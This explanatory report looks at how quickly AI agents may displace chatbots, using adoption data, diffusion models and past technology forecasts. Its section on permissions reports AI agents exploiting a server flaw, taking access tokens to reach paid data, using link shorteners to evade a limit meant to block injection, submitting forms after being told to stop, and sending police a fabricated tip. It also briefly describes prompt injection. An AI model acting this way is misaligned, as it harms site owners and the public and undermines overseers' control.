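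People are also asking agents for larger pieces of work. Johnston and colleagues took a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data, and used an automated classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. The share who sent at least one estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

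These figures measure what people asked for, so they may include large tasks that the agent failed to complete. A person counts after one large request in a month, so people who send more requests are more likely to qualify. Within a conversation, the first request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to be worth over an hour of work, which suggests that users hand over a big job and then correct the details.

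Most Codex users outside OpenAI still supervise one agent at a time. In the week before 11 June, 67.4% of users on business plans and 63.9% on personal plans never ran two tasks at once. At OpenAI the figure was 10.7%, and 28.6% of users had five or more agents running at some point. The median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock.

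Johnston and colleagues think use among OpenAI's staff may indicate what use will look like elsewhere once the obstacles to adoption are small. In January 2026, the company's lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their output tokens, and within another month about 75%. But OpenAI's staff have unlimited use, attended training sessions and work for the company that makes the product, so few other employers could expect the same result.

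### Generated content is growing too

The best breakdown of ordinary chatbot use predates most of this growth in agents. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises OpenAI's data for June 2025. Practical guidance, information and writing made up 77% of conversations, while only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. OpenAI classified the intent of 49% of messages as "asking", 40% as "doing" and 11% as "expressing".

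The "doing" category is broader than delegation because it includes any request for output. A request for a cover letter counts as "doing", although the model only generates text. In the same data, writing lost share over time and searches for information gained it. People were using ChatGPT more as an adviser, which is a different change from the one Suleyman predicted.

Image generation has grown since then. After OpenAI released its ChatGPT Images 2.0 model in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. In Brazil and Colombia, the share was more than one in ten. Even at 2025's volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, 7.8% would be nearly 200 million, though some of those messages ask the model to analyse a picture rather than make one.

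Businesses use AI heavily for content as well. In the American firms that Bonney and colleagues studied, writing and editing was workers' most common use of generative AI (85%), ahead of searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Two-thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to help people with their existing tasks. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

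Delegation could also make generation appear to decline when it has only moved to another product. OpenAI's *How people use ChatGPT*, which has data for September 2026, covers individual accounts but not enterprise customers or Codex. If a hobby programmer stops asking ChatGPT for code and gives the whole job to Codex, the data will show one fewer person asking for programming help, even though a language model now writes more code for that person.

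## How long could the shift take, and what slows it?

If firms deploy agents as fast as technology executives expected in 2025, the share of organisations with agents will climb from 10% to 90% in a little over four years. If they get only about halfway to their target, it will take about nine years. Both estimates come from a formula that two researchers at General Electric published in 1971 to describe how a new technology replaces an old one. The formula does not account for the time firms need to reorganise their work around agents, which may be the slowest part.

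### The substitution curve

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, studied cases such as detergent replacing soap and margarine replacing butter. The new product's share of the market rises slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again as it nears 100%. If f is that share, then

ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − T)

where t is the date, T is the date at which the share reaches one half, and k is the speed of the change. The fraction f/(1 − f) is the odds, the new product's share divided by the old one's. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, so two measurements are enough to draw the line and extend it. Fisher and Pry found that this fitted the data on a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well.

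In Gartner's survey of technology executives, 17% of organisations had deployed agents by mid-2025, and about 60% expected to have deployed them by mid-2027.

- At 17%, the logarithm of the odds is ln(0.17/0.83) = −1.59.
- At 60%, it is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41.
- The line therefore rises by 1.99 in two years, so k is almost exactly 1 per year.
- Going from 10% to 90% means going from −2.20 to 2.20, a rise of 4.39, which takes 4.4 years.

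On this projection, the share that has deployed agents passed 10% in autumn 2024 and will reach 90% in spring 2029. If only 35% have deployed them by mid-2027, the growth rate k falls to 0.48, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 9.1 years, and the share doesn't reach 90% until 2033.

Newer surveys make it possible to check the line, if each is about a year after the one before.

| Measure | First figure | Later figure | Time from 10% to 90% |
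|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, if executives meet their plans | 17% in 2025 | 60% in 2027 | 4.4 years |
| Gartner, if they fall well short | 17% in 2025 | 35% in 2027 | 9.1 years |
| Gartner, result of the next survey | 17% in 2025 | 37% in 2026 | 4.2 years |
| McKinsey, companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | 27% in 2025 | 40% in 2026 | 7.5 years |
| McKinsey, smaller companies | 22% in 2025 | 22% in 2026 | No progress |

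Adoption among Gartner's respondents is on schedule, and after one year it had already passed the 35% that the slow case projects after two. McKinsey's figures rise more slowly, probably because McKinsey asked whether companies were scaling agents in at least one department, which is harder than deploying an agent. Among smaller companies, the share is flat.

### What the curve assumes

Fisher and Pry assumed that the new product does the same job as the old one, and that once it has taken a few percent of the market it will go on to take the rest. Detergent fits the first assumption, because a household that buys it doesn't need soap flakes for the same wash, but a firm that deploys an agent usually keeps its chatbots. Many of the 83% of organisations without agents in Gartner's survey may not have had chatbots either. A company with 5,000 employees counts as having deployed agents if four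 people in its finance department use one. Nine organisations in ten could therefore have agents by 2029 while most of their staff still use chatbots.

The second assumption is that all organisations eventually deploy agents. If only 70% ever do, Gartner's figures imply a faster shift, taking three years to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of that final level.

The share of users who delegate work to AI is a better measure of a shift in main use, but it doesn't make the date any more certain. At the pace of Gartner's forecast, the share of active users on OpenAI's business plans who use Codex would rise from 17.3% in June 2026 to half by early 2028. On personal plans, where the share was under 1%, it would reach half no earlier than 2031.

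But Codex has spread much faster than that. Its share of users at outside organisations was barely above zero in August 2025. If that means 1%, the growth over the next ten months gives a k of about 3.6, and half of business users would be using Codex by November 2026. That date is unreliable because it depends on a guess about the starting point, and because growth in the first year often comes from enthusiasts who were waiting for the product.

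Robinson argues in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change* that simple competitive models are misleading, partly because technologies that support each other and develop together probably matter as much as rivals do. Chatbots and agents seem to be an example, because many people start an agent's task from the same app they chat in.

### When the old product keeps growing

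A new product can also spread while the old one is still gaining users. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, built a model of this for high-technology products such as memory chips, whose makers bring out a new generation every few years. Each generation spreads through the people who might want it. A new generation takes users from the old one and also attracts people whom the old one never interested. In symbols,

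old(t) = m₁F(t)[1 − F(t − τ)]

new(t) = F(t − τ)[m₂ + m₁F(t)]

where F(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted a product t years after its launch, τ is the number of years between the two launches, m₁ is the number of people who might want the first product, and m₂ is the number whom only the second one attracts.

The table assumes that 100 million people might want a chatbot, that agents appeal to another 50 million, and that agents arrive three years after chatbots. It uses an invented but ordinary adoption curve, in which about a fifth of potential users have joined by the third year and half by the fifth.

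| Years since chatbots arrived | Chatbot users, millions | Agent users, millions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 34 | 3 |
| 5 | 46 | 11 |
| 6 | 53 | 25 |
| 7 | 51 | 46 |
| 8 | 43 | 71 |

In the model, the number of chatbot users more than doubles in the three years after agents arrive before it starts to fall. In year five, a chatbot company could truthfully announce record use while an agent company truthfully announced that its users had tripled. The rise in ChatGPT messages about images in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a shift to agents, because chatbot use would rise both in the early years of the modeled shift and if no shift were coming.

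The model still assumes that people who adopt the new product drop the old one. If people keep using chatbots after they adopt agents, the decline in the last rows of the table will come later or never. As *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* (2012) points out, the model also groups people who upgrade from the old product with people who skip it. A lawyer who gives Codex a job she used to do in ChatGPT reduces chatbot use, but a warehouse manager whose first AI product is an agent doesn't.

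### Technologies that improve in steps

S-shaped curves are also popular for forecasting a technology's performance, but they have a worse record there. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies from four markets, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found long periods with no improvement followed by sharp jumps. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once or never, although many managers believed that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Effective Executive's *The Myth of S-Curves* likewise warns that most technologies show no S-shaped performance curve, and that several show more than one, with new growth after a pause.

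These findings concern performance, so they don't contradict Fisher and Pry, whose curve describes market share. They are most relevant to whether something else will replace generative models. If METR's time horizons stopped growing for a year, that would not prove that language models had reached their limit. We can also infer little from the poor results of LeCun's world models so far about how they would perform after another jump in performance.

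### Why electric factories took decades

In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly while computers and communications were improving quickly. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) looked for an explanation in the history of electric power. Thomas Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but by 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The motors' share reached about half around 1920. By Fisher and Pry's formula, those two figures imply that motors took about 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of factory power, roughly seven times as long as Gartner's executives expect agents to take.

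Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because their buildings had been designed around steam power. According to the History News Network, a single huge engine drove the whole production line through belts that all ran at the same speed, so owners stacked the floors around the engine. Machines stood where the belts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the belts, which gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-story buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one machine could stop for repairs without stopping the rest.

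But few owners would knock down a working steam factory for a benefit they had not yet seen. Architects, engineers and managers also had to learn to design the new kind of factory. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, about four decades after the first power stations opened. They attribute it to the new factories, which saved on buildings and equipment and raised output per worker.

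An office can make the same mistake with an agent. Suppose a company takes six working days to pay an invoice, with two hours of work and the rest spent waiting for three managers to approve it. If an agent does the work in a minute, the supplier still waits nearly six days. The company would gain far more by letting the agent pay every invoice under 500 euros that matches an order and sending only the rest to a manager. To do that, it would have to change its spending rules, satisfy its auditors and redefine three managers' jobs.

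The comparison probably exaggerates how long this will take, since a company can rewrite its spending rules in a few weeks and doesn't need a new building. Still, it explains how agents could be in most companies by 2029 without much effect on what those companies produce.

### What holds agents back

**Permissions and security.** An agent can do only what its permissions allow, but each permission also gives it a way to cause harm. If an agent can read email and make payments, a stranger can email it hidden instructions to pay him, an attack known as prompt injection. Companies therefore limit access, and most of the large firms in the PYMNTS survey would let agents do little more than read company directories.

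Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) shows that an agent can also misuse its permissions without any attacker. It describes cases in which Anthropic's model Claude acted on real websites, including some US government agency sites, in ways nobody had intended. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives the details:

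- Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that returned any file it asked for, read the script's own code, discovered a security flaw there, and used the flaw to run its calculations on the server.
- Testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final step of submitting a form. It submitted the form several times, because it expected another confirmation page.
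- Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser, and used them to get data for which the government charges a fee.
- Several models used free link-shortening services to get around a limit that Anthropic had put on the length of web addresses, partly to block injection attacks.

Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Persistence also makes agents useful, as when a bug-fixing agent keeps going after a failed test. Judging by its own records, the agent that broke into the university's server was also trying to do what its user wanted. Users don't want that kind of persistence, but written instructions often fail to distinguish it from the useful kind.

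On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and came to one about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It sent the police a tip claiming that the sender remembered a person matching the description, though the page described no suspect. It had been instructed not to log in or share personal information, but the instructions did not mention forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

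These cases can't show how often agents misbehave, because Anthropic reports the incidents without saying how many tasks went well. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so even a company that builds agents chose to remove a permission rather than rely on better instructions.

**Checking.** A person who delegates a task has to explain it, check the result and redo the work if the agent fails. If r is the time for explaining, c the time for checking, t the time that the task takes a person, and p the agent's success rate, then delegating saves time only when

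r + c < p × t

At the 23% success rate that OpenAI measured in March 2026, a researcher saved time on a three-hour task only if explaining the task and checking the result took less than 41 minutes. By October, the success rate was 46% and the limit was 83 minutes. The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, which understates the value of agents because half a solution often helps. It also assumes that the check catches every mistake, which overstates their value because a missed mistake can do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

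Liability could also slow the shift, because somebody has to answer for an agent's mistakes. In medicine, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation as guardrails against careless use of AI. In their guide on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. These figures are older than most agents, so they illustrate the obstacle but don't measure its effect today.

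Before deploying an agent, a careful firm will want a contract that settles who is responsible if the agent makes a mistake, and that takes time. Anthropic was clearly responsible for the false tip in Philadelphia because it was running the test. But if a bakery's agent had sent the tip while looking for new customers, the bakery, the company that sold it the agent and the developer of the model could each have blamed the others.

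**Unclear returns.** Buyers often can't tell whether an agent is worth its price. Google claimed that its agents had built an operating system for $916, and *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the claim to argue for independent evaluation. Buyers also can't tell from a cheap demonstration what daily use will cost. If a firm's programmers cost $800 a day and each used $2,400 worth of agents a day, like the median OpenAI researcher, each would have to produce four times as much for the firm to break even. Most firms spend far less on agents, but they still need enough extra output to cover the expense.

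Some gains also cancel out. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn of arms races in fields such as legal services and research. If both sides in a lawsuit use agents to write longer filings, both pay more without improving their chances of winning.

### Do organisations set the pace?

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the fullest argument that the shift will be slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

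Their argument divides progress into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. For agents, invention was training language models to use tools, and innovation was turning those models into products such as Codex and Claude Code. Adoption happens when a firm or a person decides to use one. Diffusion means changing procedures, job descriptions, laws and habits so that the product is of real use. According to Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology*, which are based on the essay, each stage has its own speed limits, such as reliability, the time people need to learn, and the law. He uses the electrification of factories as an example.

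On this view, a better model speeds up the first stage and does little for the last. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide therefore told readers not to treat the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 as support for their thesis, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) argues similarly that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than the speed of progress in capabilities will. In its example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers find faster ways of testing.

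Software is the best counterexample to slow adoption. In ten months, the share of users at OpenAI's business customers who used agents rose from almost zero to about one in six, while electric motors took two decades to go from a twentieth of factory power to half. Some firms already use coding agents to build software they would otherwise have bought.

Programmers could move this fast because they already had the equivalent of the one-storey factory. They record every change and can undo it, and their automated tests check new code in minutes. A programming team can usually change how it works without asking a regulator, and a mistake it catches before release harms no customer. Few other professions start with these advantages.

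OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters took up Codex within weeks, which shows that quick adoption is possible outside programming. But OpenAI had removed many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Few employers have done this, so the example also supports forecasts of slower adoption.

Poor product design can make people seem slow to adopt AI. According to the guide, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used the "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. The guide cites this as evidence that deployment is not the same as diffusion, but also reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. Perhaps most people had never opened the model menu, a problem OpenAI got round with a single release.

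The best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view comes from Anthropic, which has every reason to remove limits on its own progress. Its staff reported 12-fold productivity, but METR measured a rough doubling in the pace of progress. The gap suggests that some other limit, such as computing power or the time people need to decide what to try next, held back much of the extra work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale is harder to defend. Their estimate of "decades" doesn't specify how much change would count as the shift, and when people asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. They could still defend that answer if half of all programmers handed most of their work to agents. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that organisations slow the spread of AI, especially where safety is at stake, but argues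 that Narayanan and Kapoor understate its impact.

Their argument also depends on the stages being more separate than they are. Better models reduce some of the obstacles. When the success rate doubled at OpenAI, researchers could spend twice as long on checking and still benefit from delegating, so agents became useful for tasks that had not been worth delegating in March. More reliable agents would also make it safer to grant wider permissions. Liability is different, because a hospital's rule about who signs a prescription stays in force until somebody changes it, however good the model is.

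Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They don't expect self-improvement to remove the external limits, and they are probably right about hospitals and courts. But there are few external limits in software, where agents can already write, run and test code.

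## How did earlier predictions of the next phase of computing turn out?

Most of the famous predictions were roughly right about what would happen but badly wrong about when. Suleyman's forecast of computers that act for people was at least the third of its kind in four decades. The Japanese government planned such machines for the 1990s, and in the mid-1990s market researchers expected software agents to become a business worth billions of dollars by 2000. Both were at least two decades early. A 2010 forecast about smartphones came true roughly on time because everything it depended on was already on sale.

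### Japan's Fifth Generation and expert systems

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in October 1981. *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (Warren, 1982) describes the aim as "highly innovative computer systems" that would be ready for the next decade. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, based its plans on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules instead of steps, and the computer works out what follows. Given that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Clara's father and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can name Clara's grandmother without instructions for finding her. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* calls this kind of inference the "kernel function" of future computing.

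The planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project also wanted machines that could understand continuous speech with 95% accuracy and translate between Japanese and English with 90% accuracy. In *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, Watkins describes the goal as systems that would "ferret out what the user wanted and then do it", which is close to what Suleyman promised 42 years later.

The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum made a related prediction in a 1983 book written with the science writer Pamela McCorduck. His group had built expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules, for chemistry and medicine. He forecast that such "knowledge engineering" would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would be in deep trouble if it did not organise a response to Japan.

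ICOT built its machines, the largest of which had 512 processors working in parallel, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. The project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). But in June 1992 the New York Times reported, in an article that Watkins reprints, that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Expert systems made money in narrow fields such as tax software but never dominated computing.

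John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had seen the problem nine years earlier. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he had little doubt that the parallel machines would work. But he wrote that the plan also required computers with common sense, which depended on scientific discoveries that "cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, he was told "no-one".

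The project's supporters gave other reasons. Ehud Shapiro, who believed in logic programming, attended the evaluation workshop and compared it to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" because one supporter after another urged ministry officials to extend the funding. Even so, Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, conceded that ICOT had shown its approach to be practical but not superior, and that commercial uses had not followed. He said this was because ICOT lacked time and had developed its applications in an artificial setting instead of leaving the job to people who needed them. The New York Times also pointed to the computer industry, which had moved in a different direction while the project kept to its ten-year plan.

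### The software agents of the 1990s

In 1994 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab published *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*. Elon University's database of early internet predictions records her forecast that the computer would become "an intelligent, active and personalized collaborator". Users then had to start every task and monitor every event themselves, and she wrote that this "will have to change" if untrained people were to use the coming networks. She proposed "indirect management", which Brandeis University's lecture notes *Agents* describe as a process in which both the person and the agent can take the initiative.

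Maes gave no date, but market researchers did. The consultancy Ovum forecast that agent software and products would be worth at least $3.9 billion in the United States and Europe by 2000, up from an estimated $476 million in 1995, according to *Who are Investigating Software Agents for What and Why?*, an overview from BT's research laboratories. Jennings and Wooldridge cite a British market researcher in *Applying Agent Technology* who expected worldwide sales to rise from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion by 2000.

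Ovum's figures imply growth of about 52% a year, while the others imply the market would double every year. The starting points differ even more. One estimate for two regions in 1995 is 13 times another for the whole world in 1994, so the forecasters were almost certainly counting different things. Jennings and Wooldridge applied the word "agent" to everything from the tips feature in Microsoft Excel to networks of industrial control programs. They also thought most applications then using agents could have worked without them.

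The BT overview called the market predictions "perhaps overly optimistic", but warned that an information business that ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, with one year left until 2000, *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* by BT researchers Nwana and Ndumu (1999) found it unclear who was making money from agents or ever would. Most of the start-ups were losing money, hardly anybody had deployed systems of several cooperating agents, and much of the research consisted of "re-labelling" old ideas.

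Nwana and Ndumu also noticed that researchers had quietly dropped Maes's original claim. Her agent was supposed to watch the user, learn what they were trying to do and suggest better ways of doing it. By 1999 the researchers' prototypes mostly recommended films, books and CDs based on a profile. The best-known attempt at the original idea was Microsoft's animated paper clip, which Nwana and Ndumu found annoying most of the time.

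The weaker claim held up well, although few people now call the systems it described agents. Maes's group had built a music service that compared users' tastes and recommended what similar people liked. She told Edge, a website that interviews scientists, that such agents knew nothing about the restaurants or records they recommended. Microsoft bought her company, Firefly, in 1998, and online shops and streaming services now also make recommendations by comparing users' tastes.

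In MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* (1995), Maes acknowledged that agents were not yet very intelligent and that the useful ones had knowledge of only one subject. The magazine article *Intelligent Software* said the agents on sale "barely justify the name" because they typically followed rules that the user had written.

Nwana and Ndumu explain what was missing with an example much like the Lisbon trip, in which somebody wants to travel from a town near London to a city on the American East Coast. The agent has to find the airlines' systems, whose addresses keep changing. It then has to extract the fares from web pages designed for human readers, and it fails when the layout changes. The agent and the airline's computer also need the same definition of every term, because in 1999 a program knew what "first leg" meant only if somebody had defined it.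 Nwana and Ndumu thought the planning was in good shape. The agents mainly lacked a general ability to understand language, which was also why OpenAI's Universe project failed almost 20 years later.

### Chatbots in place of apps

On 30 March 2016, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told developers that "bots are the new apps". Two weeks later, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg opened Messenger to bots and showed how people could order flowers by sending a message. Neither said when the shift to bots would happen or how to measure it, but both companies invited developers to start building bots immediately.

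Developers built tens of thousands of bots, but people kept using apps. In February 2017 the news site The Information reported that Messenger's bots failed on about 70% of requests without human help. Facebook also ran an assistant called M, with human staff to handle what the software could not. It closed M in January 2018.

Most of the chatbots that were supposed to replace apps matched the user's words to a script, so they failed on unexpected phrases. They were also slower than apps. Someone ordering a pizza had to answer questions about size, toppings and address one after another, while an app could show all the choices on one screen. Mistakes did little harm, but users had no reason to change their habits. Chatbots became popular only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they succeeded by doing things that apps had not done. Most people use them through an app or a browser,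 so they exist alongside apps rather than replacing them.

### Self-driving cars

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In August 2016 Ford promised that a car without a steering wheel or pedals would be carrying passengers for a ride-hailing service in 2021. Ford never delivered the car, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the start-up developing its self-driving system.

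Google's project, now called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after Brin's deadline. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

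But on 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained the delay in his interview with Patel. Carnegie Mellon had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend gave him a flawless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, and he thought the product was very close. He now calls himself "very unimpressed by demos", because a demonstration needs to work only once.

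He describes the rest of the work as a "march of nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% the third. He says that each nine takes the same amount of work, though it removes far fewer failures than the one before. If c is the work needed for one nine, then

total work = c × log₁₀(1/failure rate)

The table applies this to a service with 500,000 rides a week.

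| Successful rides | Work so far | Failed rides each week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | c | 50,000 |
| 99% | 2c | 5,000 |
| 99.9% | 3c | 500 |
| 99.99% | 4c | 50 |
| 99.999% | 5c | 5 |

Karpathy thinks his team gained two or three nines of reliability in five years. At that rate, going from a system that works nine times in ten to one that fails once in 100,000 rides takes seven to ten years, about as long as it took to get from the forecasts of the early 2010s to a service of any size.

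Karpathy's impression that each nine takes the same amount of work comes from one team, and he was not sure how many nines that team had achieved. The writer Kevin Kelly gives a reason why each nine might take that much work on his blog The Technium. A service available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and one available 99.99% of the time is down for about 53 minutes. Kelly argues that a company cannot close that gap by doing more of the same, because it needs new equipment, new monitoring and often a new organisation.

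Karpathy's description of the industry has dated faster. In October 2025 he called self-driving deployments "pretty minimal" and uneconomical, and suspected that remote staff did more than passengers realised, though he said he did not know Waymo's system. Half a million rides a week is no longer minimal, but it is still far from his own definition of success, in which people no longer need a driving licence.

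### Two predictions that came true

In April 2010 Mary Meeker, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, forecast that within five years more people would go online with mobile devices than with desktop computers. That happened in 2014 by the measurement firm comScore's count of users, but not until October 2016, more than a year late, by StatCounter's count of pages viewed.

Meeker was extending a trend that had already started. Apple had released the iPhone in 2007 and opened its app store in 2008, and mobile networks could carry web pages. When a page failed to load, the user lost a few seconds. People already carried phones and used the web, so they had little to learn.

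Earlier forecasters of pocket computing had been less lucky. General Magic, a Californian company, designed the software for a handheld communicator that Sony began selling in 1994, but few people bought it. The company's programming language for agents, Telescript, was supposed to let software search the internet for the best mortgage and order the application form, according to a 1995 BusinessWeek article in Elon University's database. General Magic was right that both smartphones and software agents would come, but smartphones arrived about 15 years before agents.

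Cloud computing took longer still. In a 1961 speech at MIT, McCarthy said, without giving a date, that computing "may someday be organized as a public utility", like the telephone system. Companies sold time on shared computers in the 1960s, but small machines soon became cheap enough to own. His forecast came true 45 years later, in 2006, when Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet. By then, fast connections were common and one physical machine could safely serve many customers. Start-ups moved first because they had no computer rooms to replace, and most people who used the resulting services noticed no change.

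### What separates the cases

| Prediction | What was missing at the time | Cost of an error | Change asked of users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1981 | Common sense and language understanding | Low, since few people used it | Large | Missed its main goals |
| Software agents, 1994 | Language understanding | High once agents could buy things | Large | Arrived about 25 years after the forecast date, in another form |
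| Chatbots replacing apps, 2016 | Language understanding | Low | Moderate, for little benefit | Chatbots succeeded after 2022, and apps remained |
| Self-driving cars, 2012 | Reliability in rare situations | Very high | Small for passengers | First public service about three years late |
| Mobile internet, 2010 | Nothing important | Low | Small | On time or slightly late |
| Computing as a utility, 1961 | Fast, cheap networks | Moderate | Small for most people | 45 years later |

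Missing prerequisites explain most of the difference. Of the six forecasts, only the mobile one had every important prerequisite, and only it met a stated deadline on at least one measure. The chatbots of 2016 did not benefit from the fact that their errors had minor consequences, and self-driving cars were late even though passengers had to learn almost nothing to ride in them.

When errors have serious consequences, a product has to be more reliable before anyone can sell it. A music recommender that is wrong half the time is still useful, but a car that brakes correctly only 99% of the time is dangerous. Habits seem to matter most when the new product does the same job as the old one, as with the pizza bot, because the user then gives up something familiar for very little.

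McCarthy found a prerequisite in 1983 by asking who was working on it, though prerequisites are easier to spot afterwards. Nwana and Ndumu quote another warning, from a 1994 study, that nobody had yet shown that an agent trained on its user's habits could significantly reduce the user's workload.

### Present agents against the same test

Nwana and Ndumu's list of obstacles can serve as a checklist for the agents of 2026.

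| Obstacle in 1999 | What an agent needed then | What agents do now |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | A directory that somebody kept up to date | Use a search engine |
| Reading web pages | A special program for each page layout | The language model reads the page |
| Shared vocabulary | An agreed definition of every term | The model usually infers the meaning from the context |
| Old software | A translation program for each system | Operate the ordinary screens, or write the translation program |
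| Planning a task | Established planning methods, which worked well | The model plans, but loses track on long tasks |
| Following events | Definitions detailed enough to interpret the news | The model reads the news, if it has a reason to look |
| Trust and security | Safeguards that hardly existed | Rely on restricted permissions and human approval |

Language models remove most of the obstacles that stopped the 1990s agents. Nwana and Ndumu thought a useful agent should be able to compile a report from the internet on the finances of a company's six main competitors, but they wrote that virtually no system could do this. Research agents now produce such reports routinely, although somebody still has to check them.

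The last row of the table has changed least. A 1994 article in The Economist, also in Elon University's database, said that an agent "looks disconcertingly like a computer virus", since it does things on other people's computers that they may not want. Anthropic's account of Claude working around restrictions on government websites describes much the same worry. Maes, who has worked on the subject for three decades, told Wired in January 2025 that engineers had optimised agents technically but "not at all" for human design, according to MIT News.

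The consequences of errors are therefore the main remaining obstacle, and Karpathy and Patel disagreed about how closely the experience with self-driving cars applies to agents. Patel argued that much of the decade was spent teaching cars to perceive the world and handle unfamiliar situations, which language models now do without special training. Moving an agent into a new profession might then be like moving a finished self-driving car to a new city. Patel added that copying an agent costs far less than building another car.

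Karpathy agreed about the cost, and said that anything made of bits is "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. But he doubted that language models provide as much general understanding as Patel assumed. He also thought that errors in serious software can be worse than a crash, because one security hole can expose the personal details of hundreds of millions of people. He expected people to keep helping agents out of customers' sight, as remote staff do for driverless cars.

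METR's formula for time horizons gives a rough idea of how quickly agents might gain nines of reliability, each of which cuts failures to a tenth. For tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon h, the chance of failure is approximately (t/h)^β, where t is the length of the task, so each nine requires h to grow by a factor of 10^(1/β). If β is 0.6, roughly its value for Claude Opus 4.6, that factor is about 46, or five and a half doublings. If h doubles every four months, each nine takes about 22 months, which is close to Karpathy's experience at Tesla. If β is 1, each nine takes about 13 months.

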